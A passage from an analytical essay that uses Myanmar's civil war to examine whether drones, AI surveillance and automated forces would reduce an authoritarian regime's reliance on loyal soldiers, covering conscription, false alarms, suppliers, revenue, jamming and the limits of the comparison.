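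There is less evidence that the system catches draft evaders. Frontier Myanmar expected a central register to help enforce conscription, but the army still seizes people in the street. Burma News International reported that troops in Kalay were stopping young adults and people travelling alone in June 2026 (*Myanmar junta escalates forced conscription campaign with systematic roundups and arbitrary arrests*). It also reported that an underground group had counted at least 166 arrests in Yangon from April to mid-July (*Myanmar Junta Escalates Arbitrary Arrests in Yangon Ahead of New Conscription Cycle*, 2026). Recruiters can fill their quotas with any young men, so they have little use for a system that finds specific people.

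*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting threats, however advanced, forces a ruler to choose between false alarms, which create new enemies, and missed threats. Digital enforcement in Myanmar mainly targets about 50,000 people, according to Fulcrum. If a system screened all 52 million people on the register and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 52,000 false alarms, more than the number of people targeted. False alarms matter less to a regime that is willing to punish many people anyway. The military detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026, according to its own data cited by ACLED.

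Human Rights Myanmar warns that the technology is heading towards an automated "kill chain" in which algorithms make lethal decisions. The cases documented in Myanmar so far involve arrests and travel bans.

### Fuel, suppliers, money and ground

Several of the other limits on the regime had little to do with loyalty. Its aircraft need imported fuel and foreign technicians, though sanctions never cut off the fuel. Drones need less fuel and fewer technicians, and Arnold notes that they depend less on foreign supplies once an army has bought them.

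But an army that loses thousands of drones has to keep replacing them. China could restrict drone sales to the regime as it did to the resistance. Automation would therefore make a ruler like Min Aung Hlaing less dependent on soldiers and more dependent on foreign factories, unless he could build the machines and their chips at home.

Suppliers can also refuse on principle. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and the department rejected those limits in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Such a refusal restrains a government only if the government cannot get an equally good system elsewhere, and Myanmar's regime has had willing suppliers in China and Russia.

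Automated forces would need funding, as human ones do, but the source of the money matters more than the total. Myanmar's military controls the state's oil and gas revenues, which it can collect without much cooperation from the public. A ruler who depends on taxes, by contrast, needs people to keep working. Strikers in 2021 tried to exploit that need, and AI that could do officials' jobs would weaken such strikes as well as mutinies.

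Arnold found today's drones less useful outside concentrated battles in and around towns, and judged that they could not replace the infantry needed to retake and hold the military's lost territory. This is weak evidence about robots that could search a house or guard a road, the kind of machine on which the argument about automated armies depends. Even those robots would not make a burned village productive or bring its people home. But a ruler who wants only to stop others from governing could do so without restoring villages, as Myanmar's air force has shown.

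### Who gains from cheap machines

The generals would probably have done better in 2023 with an automated force. They could have reinforced northern Shan State without pulling forces from other fronts, and no brigadier could have negotiated the surrender of Laukkai. They might never have needed conscription, which gave the public a new grievance and drove many young workers to flee.

Cheap drones helped the resistance before they helped the regime. Arnold reports that resistance fighters had carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes in over 600 places by July 2025. One strike reportedly injured Soe Win, then the army's second-in-command. If only the regime had had drones, the uprising might have stayed much smaller.

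The resistance lost its lead within a few years, though, partly because of the military's jammers. Some ethnic armies bought jammers too, but Arnold found that they could not use them as widely because the military had better Chinese and Russian technology. The resistance's advantage had depended on an open market in consumer drones and on an enemy that was slow to copy it. Rulers who have watched this war have reason to react faster.

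Greater autonomy could reopen the contest between rebels and rulers, because a drone that steers itself has no radio link to jam. Rebels would gain if they could buy the chips and software as easily as they once bought farm drones, but rulers would gain more if governments controlled the supply.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of Myanmar's weapons still have crews or operators. The army's recovery in 2025 relied on tens of thousands of conscripts, so the war cannot show how an army would fare with hardly any soldiers. It shows only that a modest shift from infantry to aircraft and drones helped but was not enough by itself.

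The army's opponents were also unusually strong. Ethnic armies with decades of experience held hill country with access to foreign borders, and they gave the uprising training and refuge. Without these armies, protesters would have had far fewer places to go after the shootings of March 2021. The regime's losses are therefore a poor guide to what an uprising elsewhere could do to a loyal force, human or automated.

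Soldiers' loyalty in Myanmar was also partly forced. Many stayed because they could not leave safely, and surrendered once a siege gave them a safe way out. The war is therefore evidence about an army that did not split, which is less reliable than one that always obeys. Forced loyalty, reliance on crews and strong opponents probably made Myanmar harder for the army to control than a country with automated forces would be.

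An automated army could, however, be more vulnerable than Myanmar's in one important way, because machines that share software could fail together. Myanmar's battalions surrendered one base at a time, and each loss left the rest of the army in place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of a country's military power as well as disable it. Such a takeover would be an automated army's closest equivalent to a mass defection, and the war in Myanmar offers no evidence of how likely it is.
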